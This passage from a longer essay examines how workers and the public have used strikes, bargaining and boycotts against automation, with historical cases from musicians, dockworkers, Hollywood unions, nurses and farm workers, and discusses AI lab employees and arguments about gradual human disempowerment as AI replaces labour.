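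The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or threaten to stop work, so the letter put little direct pressure on their employers, some of whom welcomed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement from OpenAI supporting the aim.

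Support from executives makes the letter more credible to legislators and safer for junior employees to sign. It also makes the letter a poor test of workers' power, because employees were asking for something their managers were willing to accept. A better test would be whether the same people would refuse to train a model their company wanted to build.

### Labellers and moderators in Kenya

AI companies rely on many workers besides engineers, including data labellers, who sort and mark the examples that AI systems learn from, and content moderators, who remove violent or abusive material from websites. Outsourcing companies employ many of these workers in Nairobi. A *Time* investigation in 2023 found that labellers there had been paid less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to make ChatGPT safer.

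Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for the outsourcing firm Sama, tried to organise his colleagues in 2019. Sama dismissed him, citing his conduct, and he later sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content, and about 260 people lost their jobs as a result. More than 180 of them also sued. On May 1 that year, over 150 workers who had done work for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union, and in 2025 Kenyan data labellers set up their own association.

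Unlike the strikers in Flint, these workers have no dies to hold, since a company can send text and images to another country over the internet. They also have little savings to live on during a strike. Meta first moved the moderation work to a different contractor, and some of it later went to Ghana.

The Kenyan moderators have had more success in court. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta there, even though it had hired them through contractors. Workers can sue even if the company can easily replace them, but lawsuits are slow and more likely to win compensation than a say over future work. In 2025 moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance. If it grew large enough, a company that moved work to another country to escape one union would face another union there.

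### When software does the strikers' work

AI could make many other workers as easy to replace as the Nairobi moderators. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the insurance company from the earlier example buys software that costs $50,000 a day to run and can handle 80% of its claims during a strike.

| | No software | Software handles 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost per day | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
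| Cost of software per day | $0 | $50,000 |
| Wages saved per day | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Net loss per day | $800,000 | $50,000 |
| Net loss over 40 days | $32 million | $2 million |

The company will now refuse the $20 million raise, because the clerks would have to stay out for 400 days before refusing cost as much as agreeing. The software replaces 80% of their output but cuts the cost of the strike by about 94%, because the company still saves all of their wages during the strike.

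That $50,000 is also what the company gains each day by employing the clerks instead of relying on the software. It makes $800,000 after wages on a normal day and would make $750,000 with the software alone. If the software got slightly better or cheaper, the company would lose nothing in a strike and have no financial reason to keep the clerks. The clerks would lose their leverage at the same point as their jobs, so they cannot wait until layoffs begin to use it.

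The employer in the controllers' strike kept about four-fifths of the service going, using people rather than software, which suggests that 80% can be enough in practice. Insurance software might do worse than the example assumes, by approving false claims that nobody notices for months or driving away customers who want to talk to a person. But an employer decides whether to risk a strike based on what it expects the software to do, so even untested software can weaken a union in negotiations.

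The example also shows how some workers could keep their leverage. Suppose the company lays off 800 clerks and keeps 200 for the claims that the software cannot handle. If those 200 strike, the company loses $200,000 a day in income and saves $40,000 in wages. The net loss is $800 a day for each striker, the same amount each clerk could cost it before.

If the law required one of the 200 to sign every claim before the company could pay it, a strike would stop everything. The company would lose $1 million a day and save only $90,000 in wages and software costs, a net loss of $4,550 for each striker. These clerks would be in the position of the workers who made Chevrolet's engines. Their leverage therefore depends less on how much of the work AI can do than on whether the rest of the output requires the part it cannot do. The 800 who lost their jobs have no leverage in either case, unless the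 200 are willing to strike for them.

### If companies and governments no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the same weakness will spread from workplaces to whole societies. Companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, a company that keeps employing people will lose business to cheaper rivals, and a government that collects most of its revenue from automated firms will have less reason to listen to voters. People who have lost their income also have less political influence, so each change makes the next one harder to resist.

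Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an effectively irreversible process in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests, even if no AI system rebels.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil revenue can neglect schools and ignore its citizens' demands because it does not need much from them. Drago and Laine expect AI to give companies and governments a similar source of income, and companies to replace junior employees first and then more senior ones.

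The comparison is open to dispute. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. If they are right, a government can stay accountable without depending on its citizens' labour, at least where strong institutions already exist. Drago and Laine also want to strengthen democratic institutions before AI makes people less necessary. But oil never replaced the soldiers and officials who carry out a government's orders and sometimes refuse to.

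Jedlička objects that the scenarios Kulveit and colleagues describe include forces that reinforce each other but hardly any that push back, and finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so the largest upheavals might come before the most capable AI does. Opposition can still fail, however, as it did for the Fiat workers in 1980.

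Another reply is that a few groups will stay essential for some time. Data centers need electricians, and AI companies still need researchers. But *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, the researchers' leverage will soon shrink. If a few thousand of them refused to work for a month today, they would probably delay new models, but the delay would be much shorter once AI systems did most of the research. Researchers who want to influence their employers therefore have reason to act soon. But they have high salaries and valuable shares to lose, and may fear that a less careful competitor would overtake their company.

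Workers who act while their employer still needs them also have to choose a gain that will last after it no longer does. Google could easily withdraw its promise about weapons because nobody outside the company could enforce it. The UAW lost the legal use of sit-down strikes in 1939, but by then it had agreements with employers, and federal law protected its right to bargain. A union that expects its leverage to fall would do better to seek terms that a court or an arbitrator can enforce than a statement of principles. Even so, contracts usually expire after three to five years, and the union must then renegotiate with whatever leverage its members have left.

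## Bargaining over new machines

Workers who expect a machine to make them easier to replace can use their remaining leverage to demand that the employer not adopt it, wait a few years before adopting it, or get the consent of anyone whose work it copies. They can also accept the machine in return for guaranteed pay, retraining or part of the money it saves.

Suppose a machine costs a warehouse $300,000 a year and replaces ten workers who earn $80,000 each, so the owner saves $500,000 a year. If the workers could find other jobs at $50,000, they would lose $300,000 a year in total. The owner could compensate them in full and still keep $200,000, so a deal could leave both sides better off than a ban. If their other jobs paid only $20,000, they would lose $600,000, and even the owner's entire savings would leave them worse off than a ban. Even when a deal could benefit both sides, the owner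 has little reason to pay unless the workers can block or delay the machine. The people the warehouse would have hired next year also have no part in the talks.

### The musicians' recording ban

By the early 1940s, American radio stations, jukeboxes and films used recorded music, and the musicians who had made the recordings got no further pay. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), complained that in no other trade did "the workman create the machine which destroys him" (Local 802 AFM, *The Silence Was Deafening*). He believed that records had eliminated up to 60% of live music jobs.

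On August 1, 1942, the AFM's members stopped making commercial records. They could still play in clubs and on live radio, so most of them kept earning. Petrillo wanted the record companies to pay into a union fund for musicians who had lost work. The companies had stockpiled recordings, but according to DownBeat (2022), the stock was good for only about six months because it could not include songs written after July. Some singers then recorded with choirs instead of bands, until Petrillo threatened further strikes.

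Decca, which only sold records, settled in September 1943. Victor and Columbia belonged to companies that also owned radio networks, and radio profits let them hold out until November 1944. By then Petrillo had turned down a personal appeal from President Roosevelt.

The companies agreed to pay fees starting at a quarter of a cent per record (Motion Picture Herald, 1944). These came to $4.5 million between 1943 and 1947, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which now runs the scheme. The union spent the money hiring musicians for free public concerts, mostly outside New York, Chicago and Los Angeles (Time, *The Pied Piper of Chi*). The fund received about $2 million in 1947, when Americans bought some 400 million records, so the musicians' share was roughly half a cent per record.

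In 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, known as the anti-Petrillo act, which made it a crime to pressure broadcasters into hiring musicians they did not need. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 banned most payments from employers to unions, which made the fund illegal in its original form. After the AFM stopped recording again for most of 1948, the companies agreed to pay a neutral trustee instead, so musicians kept the income but their union lost control of it. The trustee still had to spend the money on free music and divide it geographically by Petrillo's formula, according to the Heinl news service (1949).

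Recording musicians gave up more than three years of recording income across the two stoppages, and the royalties went to other people. In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), Jay Berliner, a session musician who later held office in a recording musicians' association, calls Petrillo the enemy of recording musicians. He cites a 1956 magazine article that found the fund had divided $2,080,000 among 179,000 people in a year, an average of $11.60 each. Many of them earned their living outside music. The same sum would have given 1,000 displaced musicians $2,080 each, but union locals everywhere expected a share.

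Petrillo also overpriced the music. From 1951, television producers had to pay 5% of a show's budget into the fund before they could hire any musicians. By 1955, Berliner writes, 80% of those shows used recorded music from overseas. In 1958 a breakaway guild won the right to represent the television musicians. It gave up the 5% payment in return for at least one recording session for every 13 episodes. The AFM won the rebels back in 1961 by giving half the record royalties to the musicians who played on the records.

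A spokesman for the record industry, quoted in NAB Reports (1948), told a committee that more musicians had work than ever before, at much higher wages. Those gains could have been real without helping a trumpeter in a small-town theatre, because recording sessions took place in a few big cities.

### The West Coast docks in 1960

Dockworkers on the American West Coast let their employers change how they worked in return for payment. In the 1950s, work rules limited how much cargo a crane could lift in one sling and set the number of men in each gang. To preserve the stacking work for dockworkers, some cargo that arrived already stacked on pallets had to be taken off and stacked again. Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), expected to lose these rules sooner or later and preferred to be paid for them.

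The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers bring in labour-saving machinery, change their methods and stop hiring men they did not need. For each machine they used in a ship's hold, they could remove one man, as long as at least four stayed. Union members could stop work over a genuine danger to health or safety, but in any other dispute they had to keep working until the two sides or an arbitrator settled it. If members at a port stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

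In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. Part of the money guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week if machinery reduced the work, and the rest paid for benefits such as early retirement. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade. In a recession, the two sides would have had to argue over which losses the machines had caused, a difficulty Goldman's findings also suggest for AI.

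The guarantee covered only the longshoremen and clerks who were fully registered when the parties signed, a group that would shrink as its members retired. It gave nothing to people who would have started on the docks later. Partly registered "B" men, who got work only after the fully registered men had taken what they wanted, could not claim the plan's benefits either, according to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*.

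Trade grew quickly in the 1960s, helped by the Vietnam War, and the fund never had to pay the wage guarantee. In 1966 the fully registered men divided the unspent money. The agreement dealt with slings, pallets and gangs, but the shipping container soon changed the work far more. Employers could have containers packed in inland warehouses, where the union had no members. Over the next two decades the West Coast ports handled several times as much cargo with fewer dockworkers.

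In 1971 the union struck along the whole coast for the first time in 23 years. It wanted control of container work, a full week's work or pay, and an end to the fund. The new contract guaranteed weekly pay to B men too, though for half as many hours. Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the union who had helped negotiate the 1960 agreement, is quoted in Air Freight News as concluding in 1979 that the longshoremen's setback had been "only temporary". He blamed it on developments nobody had foreseen. His conclusion is fair for the men who stayed, but it leaves out those the ports no longer hired.

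The ILWU later made a similar trade. From 2008 it let employers automate whole terminals in return for what the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), calls substantial benefits. The union's current contract includes a pay guarantee and training. At one terminal in Long Beach, driverless trucks and cranes now do the work of human operators.

### The East Coast docks in 2024

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, presented the West Coast as a warning, claiming in a video that automation at terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated about 600 jobs. The shipping company Maersk replied with figures showing that the number of dockworkers paid there had grown, according to the Journal of Commerce. Those figures include everyone who was paid for at least one hour, so they could rise even if total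 work fell.

In October 2024 the ILA, the dockworkers' union, shut the ports from Maine to Texas for three days, its first coastwide strike since 1977. Its members went back to work with a 62% raise over six years, which would take top hourly pay from $39 to $63 (Fortune, 2025), and left automation for later talks. The dispute over automation was mainly about large, partly automated yard cranes that stack containers. One dockworker in an office can operate several of them, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). USMX, the port employers' alliance, answered in *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that one terminal had nearly doubled its volume with such cranes and that hours worked had risen equally.

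The contract that USMX and the ILA agreed in January 2025 combines several demands a union can make. It bans remote-controlled cranes for unloading ships and fully automated terminals, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans AI for clerical work on the docks, but the same clause refers technologies such as automatic text recognition to a joint committee, so an arbitrator may have to decide what the ban covers.

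Employers can introduce other technology after giving notice and negotiating staffing locally for up to 120 days. If the talks fail, a national committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and an arbitrator then decides. An employer that skips these steps owes $10,000 a day to a fund for the port's workers. That is $3.65 million a year, about the cost of 18 workers at $200,000 each, so a large terminal might find it cheaper to pay. However, the union may stop work if an employer found in breach refuses to admit it.

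Each new yard crane must have at least one operator while it serves ships and trucks at the same time. This still requires less labour than the older cranes did, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, and at one New Jersey terminal the extra jobs are in maintenance. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116. The ILA had said it would not accept even semi-automation. But its president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protections against automation" when members ratified the deal, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*.

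The ILA also shares directly in the gains from an older technology, the shipping container. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid a royalty on each ton of cargo in containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack. Unlike the ILWU's fixed sum, this payment grows with trade. Employers had been keeping half of the money above a certain tonnage but gave that up in the new contract. *Labor Notes* estimated that this could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports. Nearly 99% of those voting approved the contract, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

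The ILA had unusual advantages. Cargo for New York cannot easily go elsewhere for long, the shipping companies had recently had some very profitable years, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side. President Biden had also declined to use his power to suspend the strike. The bans expire with the contract in September 2030.

### Writers and actors

Hollywood's unions had less chance of keeping AI out, since a studio can use the software anywhere. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. Both won limits on AI. A studio cannot hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, as WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains. It cannot make a writer use AI, and it must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, according to LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set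 Guardrails For The Industry*.

The actors bargained mainly over digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face or voice. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a producer must normally give actors 48 hours' notice before scanning them. The studio then owns the replica but needs the actor's consent to use it in another film, and usually has to pay again.

Both unions signed new four-year contracts in 2026 without striking. The table compares the main AI terms, using the WGA's summary of its deal and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) for the actors.

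| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written scripts | Cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit | Same |
| Licensing scripts or performances to train AI | No explicit ban on training with scripts | Studio must tell the union about certain licences and discuss them if asked |
| Replica made for a film the actor worked on | Consent for each new use | Also covers replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan |
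| Replica made elsewhere | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals where an actor would earn them |
| Replica used to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already agreed to that use | Banned where use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
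| Invented AI performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Must also add "significant additional value" |

The actors gained more on AI than the writers did. The writers' leaders focused on the union's health fund, which got at least $321 million in extra contributions while members accepted higher charges. The union had less leverage than in 2023 because the industry had shrunk and fewer writers had work. Screen Daily reported that 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted on the deal, compared with about 9,000 in 2023.

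SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for what the industry called the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used an invented performer would have paid the union roughly what a human actor would have earned. Two studio sources said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the studios would not consider it because such performers were still hypothetical for them. This payment would have resembled Petrillo's fund. Studios have the most reason to refuse it early, before they know what the technology is worth, but actors are also hardest to replace then.

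The actors' contract does not define "significant additional value". SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects a dispute over the term to take about a month, and he expects the delay and the risk of damages above an actor's normal pay to deter producers. They may deter a producer who has a crew waiting, but would do less to deter a studio that plans dozens of films with AI performers and can start the process early.

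There is little evidence on enforcement. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA's contract had no rules on how studios must store digital replicas, and the union was still talking to companies about ways to track the use of replicas. The 2026 deal requires studios to limit access to replicas, and keeps them responsible if they sell one to a buyer that has not accepted the same terms. But an actor still has to find out that somebody has used a replica before the union can complain.

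The clearest ruling so far comes from journalism. The contract at the news company Politico required 60 days' notice before AI materially changed journalists' work, and human oversight when AI gathered news. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract with automated summaries of live political events and a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The breach was easy to spot because both products were public. It would be much harder to catch a studio that privately uses AI to draft a plot before hiring a writer.

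None of Hollywood's AI terms sets the number of jobs, so a studio can comply with all of them while making half as many films.

### Nurses and clinical software

Nurses' unions have mostly asked for the right to overrule the software that hospitals use to predict which patients will get worse and how many nurses a ward needs. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, argues that such systems miss what a nurse sees at the bedside and give managers a reason to cut staff. Members of its California affiliate protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in April 2024. Nearly 15,000 nurses in New York City struck in January 2026, and their demands included AI safeguards, staffing and protection from violence.

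Research partly supports both the nurses and the hospitals. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A year later, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on a different program at five hospitals, where patients were less likely to die if staff confirmed its alert within three hours. The patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways, but a union that opposed all such software could oppose some that saves lives.

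The nurses' strongest protection against displacement is a law California passed in 1999, before any of this software existed. It sets a minimum number of nurses for each type of ward, such as one for every two patients in intensive care. It also covers hospitals without a union and nurses who have not been hired yet. But if software one day let a nurse safely look after three intensive care patients, the law would keep hospitals paying for staff they could do without.

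### Is a share better than a ban?

The other cases only partly support the lesson people often draw from the 1960 dock agreement, that workers do better by sharing in the gains from a machine than by blocking it. The musicians got their share by refusing to record, and the ILA has both a royalty and a ban. Employers in all these disputes paid because the union could stop or delay something valuable, so the workers' share depended partly on the threat to block the machine.

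A ban lasts longer when the work can't go elsewhere. East Coast ports can keep automated terminals out until 2030 because ships still have to unload near their customers. A high charge on the machine can also fail if the work can move, as it did when television producers bought their music abroad. Companies that use AI for customer service or bookkeeping could move the work to another country or to a non-union supplier, so unions acting alone would find it hard to enforce a ban or a large levy.

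A share also has to be based on something measurable. Dockworkers and employers can both count tons, record companies could count discs, and an AI performer in a named role is just as easy to count. But when an insurer's clerks use AI for part of every claim, there is no obvious unit to pay on, and the company keeps the figures. A union might do better with a fixed payment, like the one the ILWU accepted, though it would gain nothing extra if the software proved more valuable than expected.

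Workers without scarce skills can also win concessions over new technology. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union, which represents cooks, housekeepers and other staff at Las Vegas casinos, won severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates a member's job. Its contracts already promised notice of new technology and training to use it. Many of these jobs require little formal training, but the union had organised most of the big casinos on the Strip, its strike deadline fell days before a major motor race, and the employers were highly profitable. A housekeeper with ten years' service would get $20,000, which is useful but does not make up for losing a career.

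Most of these deals did little for people outside the union or not yet in the trade. The musicians' fund was an exception because it took money from working members and spread it among others. The working members revolted, which is discouraging for any plan that relies on the employees who remain after automation to use their leverage for those who have left. Rules about a job protect newcomers better than guarantees to particular workers. The ILWU's guaranteed hours belonged to men already on the docks in 1960, while an operator hired in 2029 will benefit from the ILA's rule of one operator per crane. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of young workers, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data suggest, a union that cares about them would have to bargain over how many junior workers the employer hires, though current members might prefer a raise.

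American law makes such bargaining harder. Employers must negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions, but they can refuse to discuss many business decisions, and a union generally cannot strike to force the discussion. Emma May and Britt Paris, who studied the actors' 2023 contract, found that uncertainty over which category AI falls into constrains unions, according to Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector*. The AFL-CIO wants a duty to bargain over new technology, which would remove that uncertainty. Employers would still not have to agree to anything, as Amazon's workers on Staten Island have found under the existing duty to bargain.

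In its November 2026 brief, the Economic Policy Institute argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, but need unions in order to act on that knowledge. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so even a large increase would leave most without a union contract. In a companion brief, the institute proposes stronger unemployment insurance and a better safety net. Unemployment insurance could cover displaced workers without a union, but it normally requires recent earnings, so graduates who never found a first job would not usually qualify.

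## Boycotts and pressure on customers, lenders and investors

People without a union or a job can still refuse to buy a company's products, or ask shops, banks and investors to stop dealing with it. Organisers call a planned effort of this kind a corporate campaign, which puts pressure on a company through its lenders, directors, investors, customers and reputation.

Lost sales alone rarely force a company to give in. Suppose a firm sells $1 billion of goods a year to millions of shoppers and makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If 1% of its customers leave, it loses $2 million a year, so it has no financial reason to accept a demand that costs $10 million. Each shopper also knows that one purchase makes no difference, which is the free-rider problem again. But if a supermarket chain that buys a tenth of the goods drops them, the firm loses $20 million a year, and organisers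 have to persuade only the chain's managers. A firm may also give in before its sales fall, because it fears that bad publicity will put off future customers, recruits and lenders.

### The grape boycott

On September 8, 1965, more than 800 Filipino farm workers went on strike at ten vineyards around Delano, California. They wanted $1.40 an hour instead of $1.25, and 25 cents instead of 10 for each box of grapes they packed, according to the National Park Service's *Workers United*. Eight days later the National Farm Workers Association, a mainly Mexican American group led by Cesar Chavez, voted to join them, although Chavez doubted that the group was ready.

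The growers hired replacements from as far away as Texas and Mexico and brought in an unusually large harvest. In Flint, a few dozen people inside a car plant had stopped production and kept replacements out. The Delano vineyards covered about 300 square miles, and strikers there had no gate to block or machinery to hold. When they persuaded a crew to walk out, the growers could have another crew in its place the next day.

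The farm workers had an unusual legal advantage. The Taft-Hartley Act bars most unions from striking or picketing against outside firms, such as a shop that sells the employer's goods or a bank that lends it money. The ban did not apply to farm workers because federal labour law excluded them. The same exclusion had let growers refuse to recognise their unions.

In December 1965 the association called a boycott of Schenley Industries, one of Delano's largest growers. Very little of Schenley's roughly $500 million in annual sales of liquor and other goods came from grapes, so a dispute over one vineyard put a much larger business at risk. About two dozen farm workers and volunteers went to 13 cities with almost no money and found beds and offices through churches and unions. They picketed shops and bars and asked other unions not to handle Schenley's products. In April 1966, amid rumours that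 California bartenders would join in, Schenley agreed to recognise the union. One of its executives said the sales department had feared the publicity even more than any decline in sales.

Fresh grapes were a harder target because few shoppers knew who had grown them. When the union boycotted the largest grower, Giumarra, in 1967, the company shipped its grapes under other growers' labels, so in 1968 the union asked people to stop buying all California table grapes. Striking families moved to cities such as New York and Toronto, where they picketed supermarkets and urged the chains to stop stocking grapes. A chain could go a season without grapes at little cost, but the growers' crop would rot if they couldn't sell it.

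In 1969 testimony published by Speaking While Female, a union representative cited Department of Agriculture figures for the first six weeks of that year's harvest. Grape shipments to 36 large cities were 20% lower than the year before, and a box of the main seedless variety sold for at least $1 less. If a box had previously sold for $6, the two declines would have cut growers' income from those cities by a third. But the union had picked figures that suited it, and growers sold some of the grapes elsewhere, including to the Defense Department, which bought more of them for troops in Vietnam.

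Nobody knows how many people took part. Accounts of the boycott sometimes say 17 million Americans did, but according to The Harvard Crimson, that figure comes from a Harris Poll about a second boycott, which ran from 1973 to 1975.

*Victory in Delano* (Meister, 1970) reported that 26 grape growers signed three-year contracts with the union in July 1970. These growers produced half of California's grapes and employed up to 10,000 workers. Basic pay rose from $1.65 an hour to $1.80, plus 20 cents a box, and would reach $2.05 in 1972. The growers agreed to hire through the union, contribute to health and welfare benefits, and regulate pesticides through joint committees. The union promised not to strike during the contracts. Growers at the ceremony acknowledged that the boycott had done the most to make them settle.

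When the contracts expired in 1973, most of the growers signed with the Teamsters instead. The farm workers' union went on strike, and after about 3,000 arrests Chavez ended the strike and called the second boycott, according to The Harvard Crimson (1997). In 1975 California passed a law that let farm workers choose a union by secret ballot. A boycott could make growers sign contracts, but it couldn't make their workers loyal to the union. Frank Bardacke, a writer who had worked in the fields, argued in *Trampling Out the Vintage* (2011) that the union came to rely on distant supporters and neglected its own members.

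### The directors of J.P. Stevens

The textile maker J.P. Stevens was a poor target for a shoppers' boycott because it sold much of its cloth to other manufacturers and its sheets and towels under many brand names. It employed about 44,000 people, mostly in the Carolinas. Federal officials had repeatedly found that it broke the law by dismissing union supporters. In 1974 workers at seven of its plants in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, voted for a union, but two years later they still had no contract.

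In 1976 the Amalgamated Clothing and Textile Workers Union called a boycott of J.P. Stevens, which had little visible effect on the company's sales. Ray Rogers, an organiser on the union's staff, wanted to put pressure on the people Stevens's managers did business with. He worked out which other boards the company's directors sat on and who lent it money. Then he looked for firms that would lose more by keeping their ties to Stevens than by cutting them.

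One target was Manufacturers Hanover, a New York bank whose board included Stevens's chairman, James Finley, and another Stevens director, David Mitchell, who ran the cosmetics company Avon. Unions kept large deposits and pension funds at the bank, reportedly about $1 billion, and threatened to move them. Both men left the bank's board in March 1978, and Mitchell soon left Stevens's board too.

The union then turned to life insurers whose policyholders elected the board. It prepared to nominate its own candidates at New York Life, which would have forced the insurer to send ballots to millions of policyholders. That September Finley left the insurer's board, and the insurer's chairman left the board of Stevens. In 1980 the union made the same threat to Metropolitan Life, which held a large part of Stevens's long-term debt. Metropolitan's chairman reportedly urged Stevens to settle, and the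 company did so in October. These tactics largely avoided the ban on secondary boycotts because the union didn't picket the banks and insurers and mostly did what any large depositor or policyholder could do.

The union won contracts for about 3,500 workers at ten plants, with raises, seniority rules and arbitration of grievances. Stevens also promised similar terms at any other plant where the union won an election in the next 18 months. In return the union ended the boycott and agreed not to campaign against the company's lenders and directors. More than nine in ten of Stevens's workers still had no contract, and the union had given up its most effective tactic for reaching them. The company's growing legal costs and the arrival of a new chairman, who replaced Finley that year, may also have contributed to the settlement.

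### Boycotts, protests and share prices

Researchers can use share prices to measure harm that does not appear in sales. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied 133 boycotts of American companies that began between 1990 and 2005. He estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the market, then measured how far they fell short of that when a boycott was announced. If a share normally rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but rises only 0.7% on the day of a boycott, the shortfall is half a percentage point. The average shortfall over the day of the announcement and the day after was 0.46%, or $46 million for a company worth $10 billion, although investors may have misjudged the damage.

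Continuing press coverage made the reaction worse. For each earlier newspaper report about a boycott, the share price did about 0.7 percentage points worse on the next day of coverage. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) summarised this as a fall of 0.7% for every day of coverage, which overstates the effect. King's model predicts a slight rise after few earlier reports and a fall only after many.

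Organisation helped boycotts stay in the news. Boycotts run by large groups got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as those run by informal groups. Boycotts of companies at the top of *Fortune*'s list of admired firms also got far more coverage than boycotts of unranked firms, though the top-ranked companies' shares held up better at first.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King 2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy media coverage, especially if their reputations had recently declined. In studies like this one, about a quarter of the boycotts won some concession. King's samples included only boycotts that national newspapers had reported, so the rate for boycotts in general is probably lower.

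In *Do Boycotts Work?*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King says that a typical boycott has little effect on revenue. People often keep buying from companies they condemn, and others, such as animal-rights activists who boycott KFC, were never customers. King also wondered in 2017 whether so many companies faced boycotts that each could wait for public attention to move on.

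King and the sociologist Sarah Soule had earlier studied 342 protests against listed companies between 1962 and 1990. Share prices fell about 1% more than expected over the 26 days around a protest, or 0.4% once they left out cases with other major company news. The size of the crowd and an accompanying boycott made no measurable difference, but returns were four to six percentage points lower when the protest was about workers or consumers, other things being equal. Companies that had already received a lot of press coverage lost less, perhaps because investors learned little from a protest that they didn't already know. This evidence suggests that jobs are a promising subject for a campaign, but OpenAI and Google are in the news so much that another protest may not worry their investors.

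Some campaigns reduce sales. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) cites a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and a $50 million loss at Fruit of the Loom during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. In that boycott, students persuaded dozens of American universities to stop licensing their names and logos to the company's Russell brand, and the company agreed to rehire the workers. Each university's decision covered thousands of purchases, as each supermarket's did in the grape boycott.

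A company's supporters can also respond to a boycott by buying more, which Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* calls a "buycott". When the head of Goya Foods praised President Trump in 2020, calls for a boycott spread widely, but the marketing researcher Anna Tuchman and her colleagues found that sales rose by about 22% before returning to normal within weeks.

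### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops also concentrated on supermarkets, and governments later restricted the crops. American GM crops began to arrive in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The disease was unrelated to genetic modification, but it made many Europeans distrust officials who said their food was safe. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

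Friends of the Earth and other groups leafleted shoppers and pressed retailers to drop genetically modified (GM) ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, did so in March 1998, and other large supermarkets and food manufacturers had followed by spring 1999. They gave up little, since ordinary soya was easy to find and GM soya had no benefit that shoppers would notice. Once one chain advertised that it was free of GM ingredients, its rivals risked losing worried customers.

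In June 1999 five governments said they would block new GM approvals, and the European Union granted none for several years. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The supermarkets strengthened a trend that had already started. Several countries had imposed their own bans in 1997, and Green parties had since entered government in France and Germany. The campaign also succeeded without good evidence that the food was dangerous. A 2016 review by the American National Academies found no sign that GM foods were riskier to eat than other foods.

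Campaigners against AI would find the supermarket campaign against GM crops hard to copy. People who use chatbots find them useful, so giving them up is a sacrifice. AI companies also have no equivalent of the supermarkets, where a few dozen managers could take a product off sale in most of a country. School districts, universities and hospitals come closest, but each buys only a small share of what AI companies sell. Governments treated GM crops mainly as a matter of food and trade, whereas the American government sees AI as essential to its rivalry with China.

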